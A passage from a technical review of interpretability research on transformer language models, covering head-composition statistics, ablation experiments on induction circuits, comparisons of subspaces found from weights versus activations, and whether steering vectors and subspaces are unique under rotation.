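Each pair of heads therefore has a z-score, the number of standard deviations between its C² and 1/d. Wang calculated z-scores for seven models and for earlier checkpoints of some of them. The table shows the share of head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the share at least two below.

| Model | Query | Key | Value |
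|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 61% / 27% | 55% / 34% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160M, step 1,000 | 73% / 0% | 61% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| Pythia-160M, step 4,000 | 66% / 8% | 48% / 17% | 22% / 45% |
| Pythia-160M, step 143,000 (final) | 65% / 16% | 50% / 27% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B, final | 50% / 10% | 84% / 4% | 31% / 50% |

(Pythia's position encoding rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens. Wang's QK product has no such rotation, so the query and key columns for Pythia are only approximate.)

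Training first creates overlaps between heads, and pairs that overlap less than chance, which Wang calls avoidant, mostly appear later. This order is clearest for query and key composition. In value composition, 7% of pairs in Pythia-160M were already avoidant at step 1,000. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of value pairs that were avoidant rose from 0% at step 1,000 to 50% at the end of training. Avoidance might reduce interference between heads, but Wang leaves open why it is so common in value composition.

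The census also helps explain the noise in full-matrix scores. In the earlier example with 64 equal directions, a perfectly shared direction would raise the z-score to about 8. For query and key composition in GPT-2 small, the median z-score among the above-chance pairs is 16 to 18, so a perfect match along one direction would not stand out.

When most head pairs differ from chance, a significant difference is weak evidence of a special connection. Wang therefore compares each pair with others that use the same type of composition and are the same number of layers apart. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small, under a procedure meant to keep false positives to 5%. About 6% of head pairs in adjacent layers have a selected connection, compared with 12–14% of pairs ten or eleven layers apart.

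### Ablating a community of heads

A standard clustering algorithm divides the resulting network into five communities. One contains 30 heads, including all five induction heads and two of the three name movers. The induction heads stayed together in all ten runs with different random seeds.

Wang tested this community on prompts in which a block of 128 random tokens appears twice. The induction gain is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second, so it measures how much the repetition improves the model's predictions. To ablate the community, Wang replaced each head's output with its mean. The controls were random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

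| Heads ablated | Number | Induction gain lost | Median loss for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The comparison of 94.7% with 1.9% makes the map look more predictive than it is. Wang chose this community because it contained the known induction heads, which account for much of the loss by themselves. The other 24 heads are a better test of whether the weights revealed something new. Removing them caused a 13.5% loss, but removing one of the random control sets caused a 36.1% loss.

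Removing head 4.11 alone does little, but removing it after the other 24 heads are gone raises the loss from 13.5% to 72.9%. This suggests that some of the 24 can replace 4.11. To check whether the map identifies these backups better than chance, we could ablate 4.11 together with 24 random heads from the same layers.

The results in other models vary. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the corresponding community removed 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for controls. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 443 of the 1,024 heads. Ablating controls matched by layer removed 90.5% of the gain, but half of the heads in those controls had to come from the community itself. Ablating controls drawn only from outside the community removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating even random sets of heads from outside the community removed 63.5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about that model.

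Wang also ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they couple to the induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for matched random sets. The heads are known from their behaviour, but nobody had selected these neurons in advance, so this is better evidence that the weights can locate components that matter. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1% of the gain, so the contribution is spread across many neurons.

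All these experiments remove heads or neurons, not subspaces. They support the map on which components work together, but do not show which directions those components use. To find the directions, Wang pooled the couplings of all heads, which gave the two-dimensional copying subspace mentioned earlier.

### A route without a signal

A high score means that anything the writer adds along the shared directions will reach the reader, but whether the writer adds anything there depends on the input. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as a channel gated by its singular vectors. Information passes from one token to another only if the two tokens activate a matching pair of the head's QK directions and one of its OV input directions. We cannot determine how often this happens from the weights alone, so Wang says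 the map shows potential connectivity rather than traffic.

In GPT-2 small, component 8.3.0 of head 8.3 has a higher query score with the name mover head 9.9 than any component of any other head, including the S-inhibition heads. Yet removing it changes the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues found that 8.3 attends to earlier words that would make sense as a continuation. After a verb such as "eating", about 35% of its attention went to an earlier noun that suited the verb, but only 5% to one that didn't. The route to 9.9 may therefore matter for other kinds of text, but the evidence is weak, because adding the component's output to the stream raised 9.9's attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent.

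A route with a low score may still be used, because averaging over a head's other directions can hide a narrow channel. Only a score of exactly zero rules out a direct route, and even then a component in between could pass the signal on.

Activations can provide some of the evidence that the weights alone lack. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. We would expect none by chance. The activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. We would see this if the first neuron in each pair drives the second, although both could be responding to the same earlier signal.

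Dormant directions are the hardest case for a method based on weights, because we can see that they are dormant only by running the model. The dormant part of the misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found, for example, would pass any test for a route in the weights.

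## Whether subspaces from weights and from activations agree

A direction found from the weights may belong to a route that no input uses. A direction found from activations may have high variance even though no component reads it, or it may reflect the researchers' choice of prompts. Because these mistakes have different causes, the two methods are unlikely to return nearly the same direction by coincidence.

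Agreement between two methods is not evidence that a model uses a subspace if the methods share a bias. Wang compared two common ways of picking important directions from activations. Activation PCA takes the directions along which the activations vary most, and the outlier method takes the individual coordinates with the largest activations. In five of six models, the first principal cosine between the two methods' planes was between 0.93 and 0.998. This agreement doesn't show that the models use those planes, because both methods select for large activations.

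### When disagreement is expected

Weights show every route that the model could use, while activations show only what a particular set of texts exercises. For a single direction, there are four possibilities:

| | Activations vary along it | Activations hardly vary along it |
|---|---|---|
| A later component reads it strongly | Possibly a working channel | A dormant direction, or a route these texts do not exercise |
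| Later components barely read it | Variation without an effect | Probably no role |

The two methods can also disagree because one ranks directions by how much the weights amplify them and the other by the variance of the activations. Suppose a head multiplies the component along direction A by 10 and the component along B by 1, and the activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along A and 5 along B. A ranks first by weights, but B ranks first by variance. The head receives the product of the two, which is 1 for A and 5 for B. If the standard deviation along A rose to 1, A would contribute 10 and matter more than B, though B would still have more variance.

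The activation subspace should lie inside the subspaces that the relevant components write and read, but we shouldn't expect it to equal them, because they may be much larger. For example, an attention head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions, but the position signal needs only one.

### Reader-writer PCA

The most extensive comparison so far is Wang's, which uses a method called reader-writer PCA to build a plane mainly from the weights. It scores a unit direction v by how strongly the model's matrices read or write along it:

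vᵀSv, where S = Σ XXᵀ / ‖X‖².

The sum runs over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, plus the model's embedding and output matrices. Dividing by ‖X‖², the sum of the matrix's squared entries, makes each matrix contribute equally to the total. For example, if one matrix uses only the direction (1, 0) and another uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, S has the entries 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so (1, 0) accounts for three quarters of the total.

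The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the matrices use most overall. Wang keeps the top ten and selects two of them for induction. Induction depends on position, so these two are the ones that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token. GPT-2 has a matrix of position embeddings, so this step needs only the weights.

The Pythia models, which rotate queries and keys instead, have no such matrix. For these models, Wang runs 32 sequences of random tokens and averages the activations halfway through the model at each position. The selection therefore uses activations in three of the six models. The selection is at least stable, since using anywhere from 4 to 128 sequences in Pythia-160M gave the same pair of directions.

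A high score doesn't guarantee that a direction is a communication channel. The score adds reading and writing together, so a direction that many heads read but none write can still rank highly. The score also treats the query and key matrices separately, so unlike the coupling coefficient, it counts key directions that no query matches.

### Deleting the planes

Wang deleted each plane by setting the residual stream's component in it to zero before every layer and before the final output. The table shows how much of the induction gain this removed, and then the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. The last two columns give the principal cosines between the reader-writer plane and the other two planes.

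| Model | Activation PCA | Reader-writer PCA | Outlier coordinates | Cosines with activation PCA | Cosines with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87.4%, +7.0 | 92.3%, +1.6 | 57.5%, +4.2 | 0.29, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.00 |
| GPT-2 medium | 88.5%, +7.7 | 82.5%, +3.4 | 71.2%, +5.1 | 0.25, 0.01 | 0.16, 0.00 |
| GPT-2 large | 86.6%, +3.4 | 81.8%, +1.3 | −19.0%, +1.8 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.01 |
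| Pythia-160M | 42.0%, +3.8 | 95.8%, +8.1 | 35.4%, +2.4 | 0.66, 0.12 | 0.59, 0.00 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 78.0%, +7.2 | 85.9%, +9.7 | 83.5%, +6.9 | 0.26, 0.02 | 0.21, 0.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84.5%, +8.2 | 89.5%, +8.6 | 36.5%, +8.4 | 0.83, 0.26 | 0.84, 0.34 |

Deleting a random plane removed at most 3% of the gain in any of these models. (Wang left out GPT-Neo-125M, where even random planes removed 60–98%.)

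Wang correctly concludes that the reader-writer plane is distinct from the other two, since its second cosine with either is never above 0.35. But the planes still overlap more than chance, and calling them distinct hides how much the overlap differs between models. In GPT-2 small, the average squared cosine between the reader-writer and activation-PCA planes is about 0.045, or 17 times the 0.0026 expected for random planes. In Pythia-6.9B it is about 0.38, hundreds of times the chance level, because the planes nearly share one direction.

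The percentages in the first two columns look similar for GPT-2 small, but the two deletions do different things. The induction gain is the difference between the losses on the two copies of a sequence, so it can shrink even if the model gets worse at everything. The separate losses, in nats, show what happened:

| Model | Copy of the sequence | No deletion | Reader-writer PCA | Activation PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
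| GPT-2 small | First | 12.56 | 12.84 | 18.40 |
| | Second | 0.25 | 11.89 | 16.84 |
| Pythia-6.9B | First | 12.76 | 16.78 | 13.79 |
| | Second | 0.34 | 15.47 | 11.87 |

In GPT-2 small, deleting the reader-writer plane barely changes the loss on the first copy, where there is nothing to copy. The loss on the second copy rises almost to the level of the first, so the model now benefits little from the repetition. Deleting the activation-PCA plane makes the model much worse on both copies. In Pythia-6.9B the pattern reverses, and deleting the reader-writer plane does more damage to the first copy.

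The results on ordinary text are similar. In GPT-2 small, loss rises by 1.6 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a fifth. When Wang instead ablated the community of 30 heads, nearly all of the induction gain disappeared but text loss rose by only 0.51 nats. Most of the 1.6 nats is therefore probably damage to something other than induction. In the Pythia models, loss rises by 8 to 10 nats, which is too much for the deletion to be specific to induction. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so with any realistic starting loss, these models end up about as bad as guessing, or worse.

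Some of the damage may come from using zero as the replacement value, particularly for the outlier coordinates, which Wang chose for their large activations. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the difference between weights and activations, because only the reader-writer method selects directions for their relation to position. When Wang deleted the top two reader-writer directions in Pythia-160M without this selection, the model lost only 46% of the gain, close to the 42% for activation PCA. Most of the advantage in this model therefore came from the selection. A fairer test would apply the same selection to the top ten directions from activation PCA.

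### Choosing singular directions for each input

Other methods use both sources from the start. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, take candidate directions from a head's weights and use the activations on a given prompt to choose among them. The singular value decomposition of a head's QK product splits its attention score into up to 64 terms:

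xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ = Σₖ sₖ(xᵢᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀxⱼ).

Here sₖ is the strength of the k-th part, uₖ is its query direction and vₖ is its key direction. (The full method adds one coordinate to each vector so that the matrix also includes the head's bias terms.) A term is large only if sₖ is large, the query token has a substantial component along uₖ, and the key token has a substantial component along vₖ.

Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the remaining terms as signal. For example, if the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the last four add up to zero, so the signal is 6 and 3, which together give the whole score of 9. In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the signal usually had no more than 20 terms and often only two or three.

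The signal's directions define a small query subspace and a small key subspace for that head and pair of tokens. To find the signal's source, the method measures how much each earlier head wrote into these subspaces. Franco and Crovella found that the relevant directions depend on the input, whereas Merullo and colleagues relied mostly on composition scores, which are the same for every input. Franco, Rohr and colleagues later used the same decomposition to trace a circuit for each prompt, but used a different rule to identify the signal.

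The rule for noise keeps only positive terms, so it can miss signals that lower a token's score. These signals matter because a head's attention depends on how one token's score compares with the others. In GPT-2 small, for example, the position signal works largely by lowering the name movers' attention to the repeated name. If that name is "John", the signal may not appear in the score for "Mary", and the rule discards the negative terms in the score for "John". Decomposing the difference between the two scores would avoid this.

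Sparse decomposition can't test whether subspaces from weights and from activations agree, because it chooses activation components from a list of directions taken from the weights. The result therefore always lies in the head's read subspace. The method can still show which of those directions an input uses.

### Weighting subspaces by the data

We can also compare subspaces from the weights after scaling each direction by how much the activations vary along it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Several heads in one layer attend to the previous token, and the comparison was meant to show whether they copy information from the same part of the residual stream.

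If W is a head's OV product, WᵀW describes which directions it reads and how strongly, and WWᵀ does the same for writing. The similarity between two such matrices is

⟨M₁, M₂⟩ / (‖M₁‖ ‖M₂‖),

where ⟨M₁, M₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. To include the data, they first find the principal directions of the activations and multiply W by the spread along each one.

Weighting by the activations can greatly change the measured similarity between two heads, even when their weights stay the same. Suppose that, in three dimensions, one head reads the first and second coordinates and another reads the first and third, all with equal strength. Their unweighted similarity is 0.5. If the activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the others, the weighted similarity is above 0.999. If they vary a tenth as much, it is about 0.0001.

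Weighting by the data also changes the similarity expected by chance. Without weighting, random heads of the size in this model have an average similarity of about 0.143. There is no formula for the weighted average, so Bushnaq and colleagues estimated it by generating random matrices and multiplying them by the same data. This control is necessary because even unrelated heads will look similar when most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions.

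Similarity was near or slightly below this chance level for what the heads read, and near or slightly above it for what they wrote. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak, but take them as a tentative sign that the heads read different information, perhaps because one head could not carry it all.

The weighting is less useful when one direction has much more spread than the others. The similarity depends on the fourth power of the spread, so a direction with ten times the spread counts 10,000 times as much. In the GPT-2 activations that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction has nearly all the variance, so data weighting would mostly measure whether two heads both read that direction. We could detect this with the control, because random heads would also have a similarity close to 1, but we could learn little else from the measure.

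### Testing which directions real inputs use

If weighting by data identifies directions that matter, removing the low-scoring ones should do little harm. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, tested this by deleting parts of the QK product in seven pretrained transformers. They scored the k-th part as

sₖ√(aₖbₖ),

where aₖ is the variance of the tokens along the query direction and bₖ the variance along the key direction. The reason for using variance is that attention depends only on differences between tokens. If every token has the same key component, the part adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax removes it, however large the singular value is.

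The researchers compared this ranking with one based only on singular values. For each ranking, they kept the highest-ranked parts that together made up 70% of the total score. They tested this in layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa-base, a model that answers questions by selecting a span of text. On news articles, the model's F1 score was 59.77 with the data-weighted ranking and 20.73 with the singular-value ranking, even though the latter kept roughly ten more parts per head. The unmodified model scored 70.81. A strong direction in the weights can therefore matter less than a weaker one along which tokens differ more.

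The same change of ranking improved an image model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the size of the benefit varies, but the change consistently helped in the comparisons that Sanyal and colleagues report. The scores also need little data. In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, measuring the variances on 100 examples instead of 19,548 changed F1 by at most 0.25.

But the score is an incomplete measure of importance. On another question-answering dataset, discarding 30% of the total score in those last four layers removed more than half of the parts but reduced F1 only from 83.01 to 82.85. Discarding the same share in layers 4 to 7 reduced F1 to about 52. Sanyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the last layers have more spare capacity. Errors in earlier layers can also spread through more of the model.

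Another possible reason is that the formula can miss directions that matter. If every token has the same nonzero query component, aₖ and the score are both zero, but the part still affects attention when the keys differ, because it favours some tokens over others for every query. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar case in their model, where a query direction that is active on almost every token interacts with a key direction that responds to punctuation, which helps several heads attend to earlier punctuation. Using the average squared query component instead of its variance would fix the formula.

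### Agreement produced by training

The methods discussed so far treat weights and activations as separate sources, but the model learned its weights from its activations. For a matrix that computes y = Wa, each token contributes

δaᵀ

to the gradient, where a is the input activation and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Every row of this contribution is a multiple of a. Training therefore tends to change a query or key matrix along directions where the activations are large. An output matrix is different, because the stream is on its output side, so the changes follow δ instead.

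In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) made 14 comparisons between base models and versions fine-tuned on instructions or preferences. They calculated the share of each weight change that fell in a 50-dimensional subspace and divided it by the share expected by chance. They did this for two subspaces, one containing the main directions of the activations and the other containing the directions to which the model's final output matrix responds most strongly.

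| Matrices | Main activation directions | Main output directions |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Attention and MLP output | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The changes to the query and key matrices overlap with the 50 main activation directions about twice as much as expected by chance. This is a modest effect, because in a 4,096-dimensional stream only about 2.5% of the change lies in those directions.

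A smaller experiment on Pythia-410M suggests that the overlap doesn't depend on what the model is learning. Further training on plain text, on example answers and on preferences all produced it. For the raw gradients, the ratio was between 7.6 and 10.0. Ruscio and Thompson then paired each token's δ with a different token's activation, which destroys any relation between the error and the information in the activation. The ratios barely changed, at 7.9 to 9.8. The optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient, roughly halved the ratios.

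The directions a head reads will therefore probably overlap somewhat with those along which activations vary, even if the shared directions have nothing to do with the task. A comparison with random subspaces will make this overlap look more meaningful than it is. A stricter baseline would use the read subspaces of other heads in the same layer, which were trained on the same activations. However, Ruscio and Thompson measured changes late in training, not complete matrices, so we don't know how much of the overlap in a finished model arises this way.

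Output matrices became related to the model's predictions much earlier in training. In Pythia-410M, the share of their weights in the main output directions peaked at 2.5 times chance around step 1,000 and fell to 1.3 times chance by step 143,000. Their overlap with later activations is simpler to explain, because whatever a head writes becomes part of the stream. Later activations will therefore vary along the directions it writes to, whether or not anything reads them.

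### What an agreement test should report

A single cosine between two subspaces leaves out most of what we need to know. A useful report would include:

- both subspaces, with their dimensions, all the principal angles between them, and the components whose weights were used;
- the overlap with and without weighting by the data, and the texts that supplied the activations;
- the overlap expected by chance, from random subspaces passed through the same weighting and, where possible, from unrelated heads in the same layer;
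- the effect of intervening separately on the parts that the two subspaces share and the parts that they don't.

The last item matters most when the subspaces only partly agree. Ruscio and Thompson's experiment shows how to do it, although both of its subspaces come from the weights. They computed a direction from the output vectors of a set of target words and partly removed it from the output matrices of four versions of Pythia-410M. This lowered the log-probability of the target words by about 4 nats, but raised perplexity on other text by 31–65%.

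They then split the direction into the part inside the 50 main output directions and the part outside. Removing the inside part lowered the targets by 3.0–3.6 nats and doubled or tripled perplexity. Removing the outside part lowered the targets by only 1.3–1.5 nats but did not measurably raise perplexity. Random edits of the same size as the original edit changed the targets by 0.02–0.03 nats on average. The split showed that the general damage came from the part that overlapped with the main output directions.

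The same approach would clarify Wang's comparison. In GPT-2 small, every direction in the reader-writer plane has at least 92% of its squared length outside the activation-PCA plane, so removing the overlap first should make little difference to the effect of deleting the reader-writer plane. In Pythia-6.9B, the closest direction has only about 31% of its squared length outside the activation-PCA plane. If deleting that nearly shared direction alone removed most of the induction gain, the two methods would have found the same thing, and the differences between their planes would matter little. If deleting the rest of each plane also had a large effect, the model would probably depend on more directions than either method had found.

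For the position signal in GPT-2 small, we could compare the direction that Makelov and colleagues learned from swaps with the output directions of the components that Merullo and colleagues chose in heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. On average, a random direction would have 0.4% of its squared length in the span of those three output directions. If the learned direction had most of its squared length in that span, and swapping only that part had nearly the full effect, the weights and the swaps would identify the same channel. A large effect from the part outside the span would suggest that other heads write the signal, or that the swap uses a pathway that ordinary sentences do not.

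## Uniqueness under rotation and against rival subspaces

Even if analyses of the weights and the activations identify the same subspace, another subspace might pass the same tests. When researchers ask whether a subspace is "unique under rotation", they may mean any of four changes, each with different consequences.

| What changes | What happens | What follows for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stream and all the weights rotate together | The outputs stay the same, and every subspace rotates with the stream | Coordinate numbers mean nothing, but claims about subspaces survive |
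| The axes inside one subspace rotate | Swapping or deleting the subspace has the same effect as before | A claim about a single axis needs other evidence |
| A different subspace replaces the original | The effect may or may not stay the same | The published subspace may be one of many |
| A swap holds a different remainder fixed | The effect can change although the subspace is the same | The result depends on the remainder as well as the subspace |

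### Rotating the whole stream

Suppose we rotate the residual stream by R and adjust all the weights to match. A subspace with basis V becomes the subspace with basis RV, and swapping the activation's component in it produces exactly R times the old patched activation, which the adjusted weights process as before. The position direction in GPT-2 small would have new coordinates, but its effect on the answer and its angles with the directions that the heads read and write would stay the same.

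Normalisation complicates this. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γᵢ. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect the divisor, but it can change how the gains act. In two dimensions, gains of 2 and 1 form the matrix [2 0; 0 1]. Rotating this matrix by 45° gives [1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5], which no pair of gains can reproduce because it mixes the coordinates. Rotating it by 90° gives [1 0; 0 2], which only swaps the gains.

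We can remove the problem by multiplying the gains into the weight matrices that read the normalised vector. This doesn't change the model's outputs, and any rotation then works. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves this and uses it to compress models. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the subtraction has to move into the neighbouring weights too.

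If the gains stay in the normalisation layers, far fewer rotations are exact. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that an RMSNorm model then allows only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and may flip their signs. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. A LayerNorm model allows only reorderings and a flip of all the signs together. In a numerical check on seven models, allowed changes moved the logits by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2 moved them by 105.8.

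These results are compatible because they concern two ways of writing the same function. The gains distinguish coordinates in the stored weights, but we can multiply them into other matrices without changing any output. The gains are therefore not evidence that coordinate 417 represents something.

The symmetry also depends on which part of the model we examine. Inside an attention head, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by the transpose of its inverse without changing the attention scores. Rotary position encodings reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that angles between two keys are not properties of the function a model computes. Λ doesn't change the subspace of the residual stream that a query matrix reads, so it doesn't affect the projection kernel, which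 compares such subspaces.

Yao and colleagues also list which quantities each kind of change preserves. Any invertible linear map preserves the span of a set of directions and the dimension of an intersection. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve angles, including principal angles, and only rotations preserve lengths. Doubling everything that an RMSNorm model writes to its stream leaves the outputs almost exactly the same, so "steering with strength 3" means little unless we know the typical length of the stream's vectors.

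One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so an angle between two keys is a fact about the trained model. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that the angle is then a fact about one training run, and that anyone who claims more has to show that it recurs in other runs.

### Whether training favours certain axes

Rotating the coordinates leaves the loss unchanged but changes the steps that the usual optimisers take. Suppose the gradient is (5, 1). Sign descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, moves along (1, 1), which is 34° away from the gradient. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis, it moves exactly along the gradient. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARO* that the geometry behind both sign descent and Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, changes under rotation in this way.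 Two models that compute the same function in different coordinates can therefore come to compute different functions when we train them further.

This can lead training to favour individual coordinates, as can the gains, which are also learned one coordinate at a time. That may help explain why some coordinates have unusually large activations. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove these outliers before storing the numbers in 4 bits. The rotation itself leaves the outputs unchanged, so the large values don't have to sit on single coordinates for the model to work. The direction with the large activations still exists after the rotation, and deleting it would do the same damage, but it is spread over many coordinates.

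Training doesn't seem to need a particular basis. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the network. Across 25 runs, 13 different rotations led to models of the same quality. In another experiment, an extra loss term pushed the models toward a randomly drawn basis, and they adopted it with no drop in quality. These averages exclude runs that failed to converge, including four of the nine ordinary training runs. The experiments show that many bases work when imposed, but not that ordinary training treats all bases equally. A coordinate axis is a reasonable candidate for a feature, as long as we compare it with axes from random rotations.

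### Choosing axes inside a subspace

Swapping a whole subspace can't distinguish between sets of axes inside it, so we need an experiment or measurement that treats the sets differently before we can prefer one.

Distinct singular values are one source of such evidence. If a head's matrix amplifies two directions by 2 and 1, its singular value decomposition determines those directions uniquely, apart from their signs. If it amplifies both by 2, any rotated pair in the same plane fits equally well. When the values are nearly equal, small changes to the matrix can rotate the directions substantially. Changing both zeros in [2 0; 0 1.98] to 0.02 turns the singular directions by 32°, while the same change to [2 0; 0 1] turns them by only 1°. A claim about one singular direction should therefore include the gap between its singular value and the neighbouring ones.

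Even a large gap shows only that one matrix acts differently on the axes. Another head that reads the same plane may have different singular directions. In the three-dimensional subspace for list positions, each axis comes from a different head, and that is a good reason to distinguish them. But each object occupies a wedge of the space, so no axis represents "the second object".

MLP neurons provide another kind of evidence. A neuron applies a non-linear function to the activation's component along one direction, so mixing that direction with another would usually change what the neuron computes. If the axes of a subspace match the input directions of separate neurons, the network's computation distinguishes them from rotated axes. The most direct evidence would be that swapping one axis at a time changes one variable and no others.

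Sparse autoencoders also return individual axes, but these come partly from assuming that the model's own features are sparse, and they are only as good as that assumption. Without a sparsity penalty, any invertible mixing of the features and their coefficients gives the same reconstruction. Yao and colleagues note that the penalty reduces this freedom to reordering the features and flipping their signs.

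### Steering vectors with the same effect

Rotating axes within a subspace never gives a truly different subspace, but other subspaces might have the same effect on behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is always so for steering vectors. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how fast each output logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. To a linear approximation, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by αJv. If J sends some vector n to zero, then

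J(v + n) = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same effect. The vectors equivalent to v form the class v + ker J, where ker J is the null space of J.

The class contains something besides v only if J has a nontrivial null space. J has a row for each of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens and a column for each of the stream's few thousand dimensions, so it can have full rank, as Venkatesh and Kurapath concede in an appendix. Its null space would then contain only zero, and the proof would not establish any alternative to v.

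J does send one direction to zero on each prompt, because the final normalisation ignores the length of the last activation. The proof still fails, because that direction can differ between prompts and the paper's definition of equivalence requires the same outputs on every prompt. LayerNorm models are an exception, because LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates before any component reads them, so adding the same number to every coordinate never changes the output. GPT-2's query matrices may respond to this direction, but LayerNorm removes it before they act. The two models in the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, use RMSNorm, which has no such direction.

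A weaker version of the argument still holds when J has full rank. If J maps some directions to much smaller output changes than others, we can add a moderate amount of one of those directions to v without changing the output much. Uniqueness is then a matter of degree, given by how far we can move from v before the output changes by more than some tolerance. Finding that distance requires measuring J or intervening along many directions.

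Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from activations instead. On 200 prompts, the activations varied appreciably along 57–63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 116–139 of 2,048 in Qwen. The paper reports null spaces of about 94% and 86–88% of the stream, but those percentages fit a stream of 1,000 dimensions. The actual widths give about 98% and 93–94%. If each prompt supplied one activation, the activations could vary along at most 199 dimensions in any model, so the estimated null space had to cover over 90% of each stream. More importantly, a direction along which activations don't vary may be dormant, in which case it isn't in the null space of J. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimated null space matches that of J.

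Their main experiment compared text steered with v and text steered with v plus a random perpendicular vector. They used classifiers to score five traits, including formality and sentiment. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also measured how far the logits moved when the perpendicular vector was as long as v:

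| Model | Change from adding the perpendicular vector, relative to the change from v | The paper's ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54–84% | 0.47–0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85–105% | 0.67–0.73 |

If the perpendicular vectors were in the null space, the percentages would be close to zero. In Qwen, a random vector moves the logits about as much as the steering vector does. The two kinds of steering therefore produce different outputs that happen to get similar trait scores.

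The ratio R was meant to show that perpendicular additions do little. It divides the change from adding a perpendicular vector to v by the change from replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v both removes one vector and inserts another. If J had no weak directions, and every direction had an equally large and unrelated effect on the logits, R would be 1/√2, or 0.71, which is the value for Qwen.

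The researchers also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. The two vectors might be equivalent for steering sentiment, but the scores would also be close if neither vector changed sentiment much. Comparing text steered with each vector to unsteered text would distinguish these cases.

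In another test with different kinds of prompt, the difference between v and its perturbed version reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores. That explanation is doubtful, because the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make it smaller.

The paper is right that one behavioural score isn't enough to single out a steering vector, although the many refusal directions found by gradient descent are better evidence for this. The paper doesn't show that many vectors have the same effect on everything the model outputs.

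Swapping rules out more rival directions than steering does, because a swap also uses the direction to measure the difference between the inputs. Suppose n is perpendicular to v and has the same length, but doesn't affect later components, and the inputs don't differ along it. Steering with v + n works as well as steering with v, but swapping along v + n has only half the effect of swapping along v. If the inputs differ along n as much as they do along v, swapping along v + n has the full effect. This is how the misleading direction in the three-unit network matched the intended one.

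An average swap effect is also only one number, while a direction in GPT-2 small has 767 free parameters. Many directions will therefore produce the same average effect. Testing more kinds of input and measuring more than one output leaves fewer candidates. We can also look for rivals by repeating the search with the first subspace excluded, then checking whether earlier components write along the new one.

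### What a swap holds fixed

An ordinary swap does not change the part of the activation perpendicular to the subspace. This works well if the model's other variables are represented perpendicular to the subspace, but they may not be.

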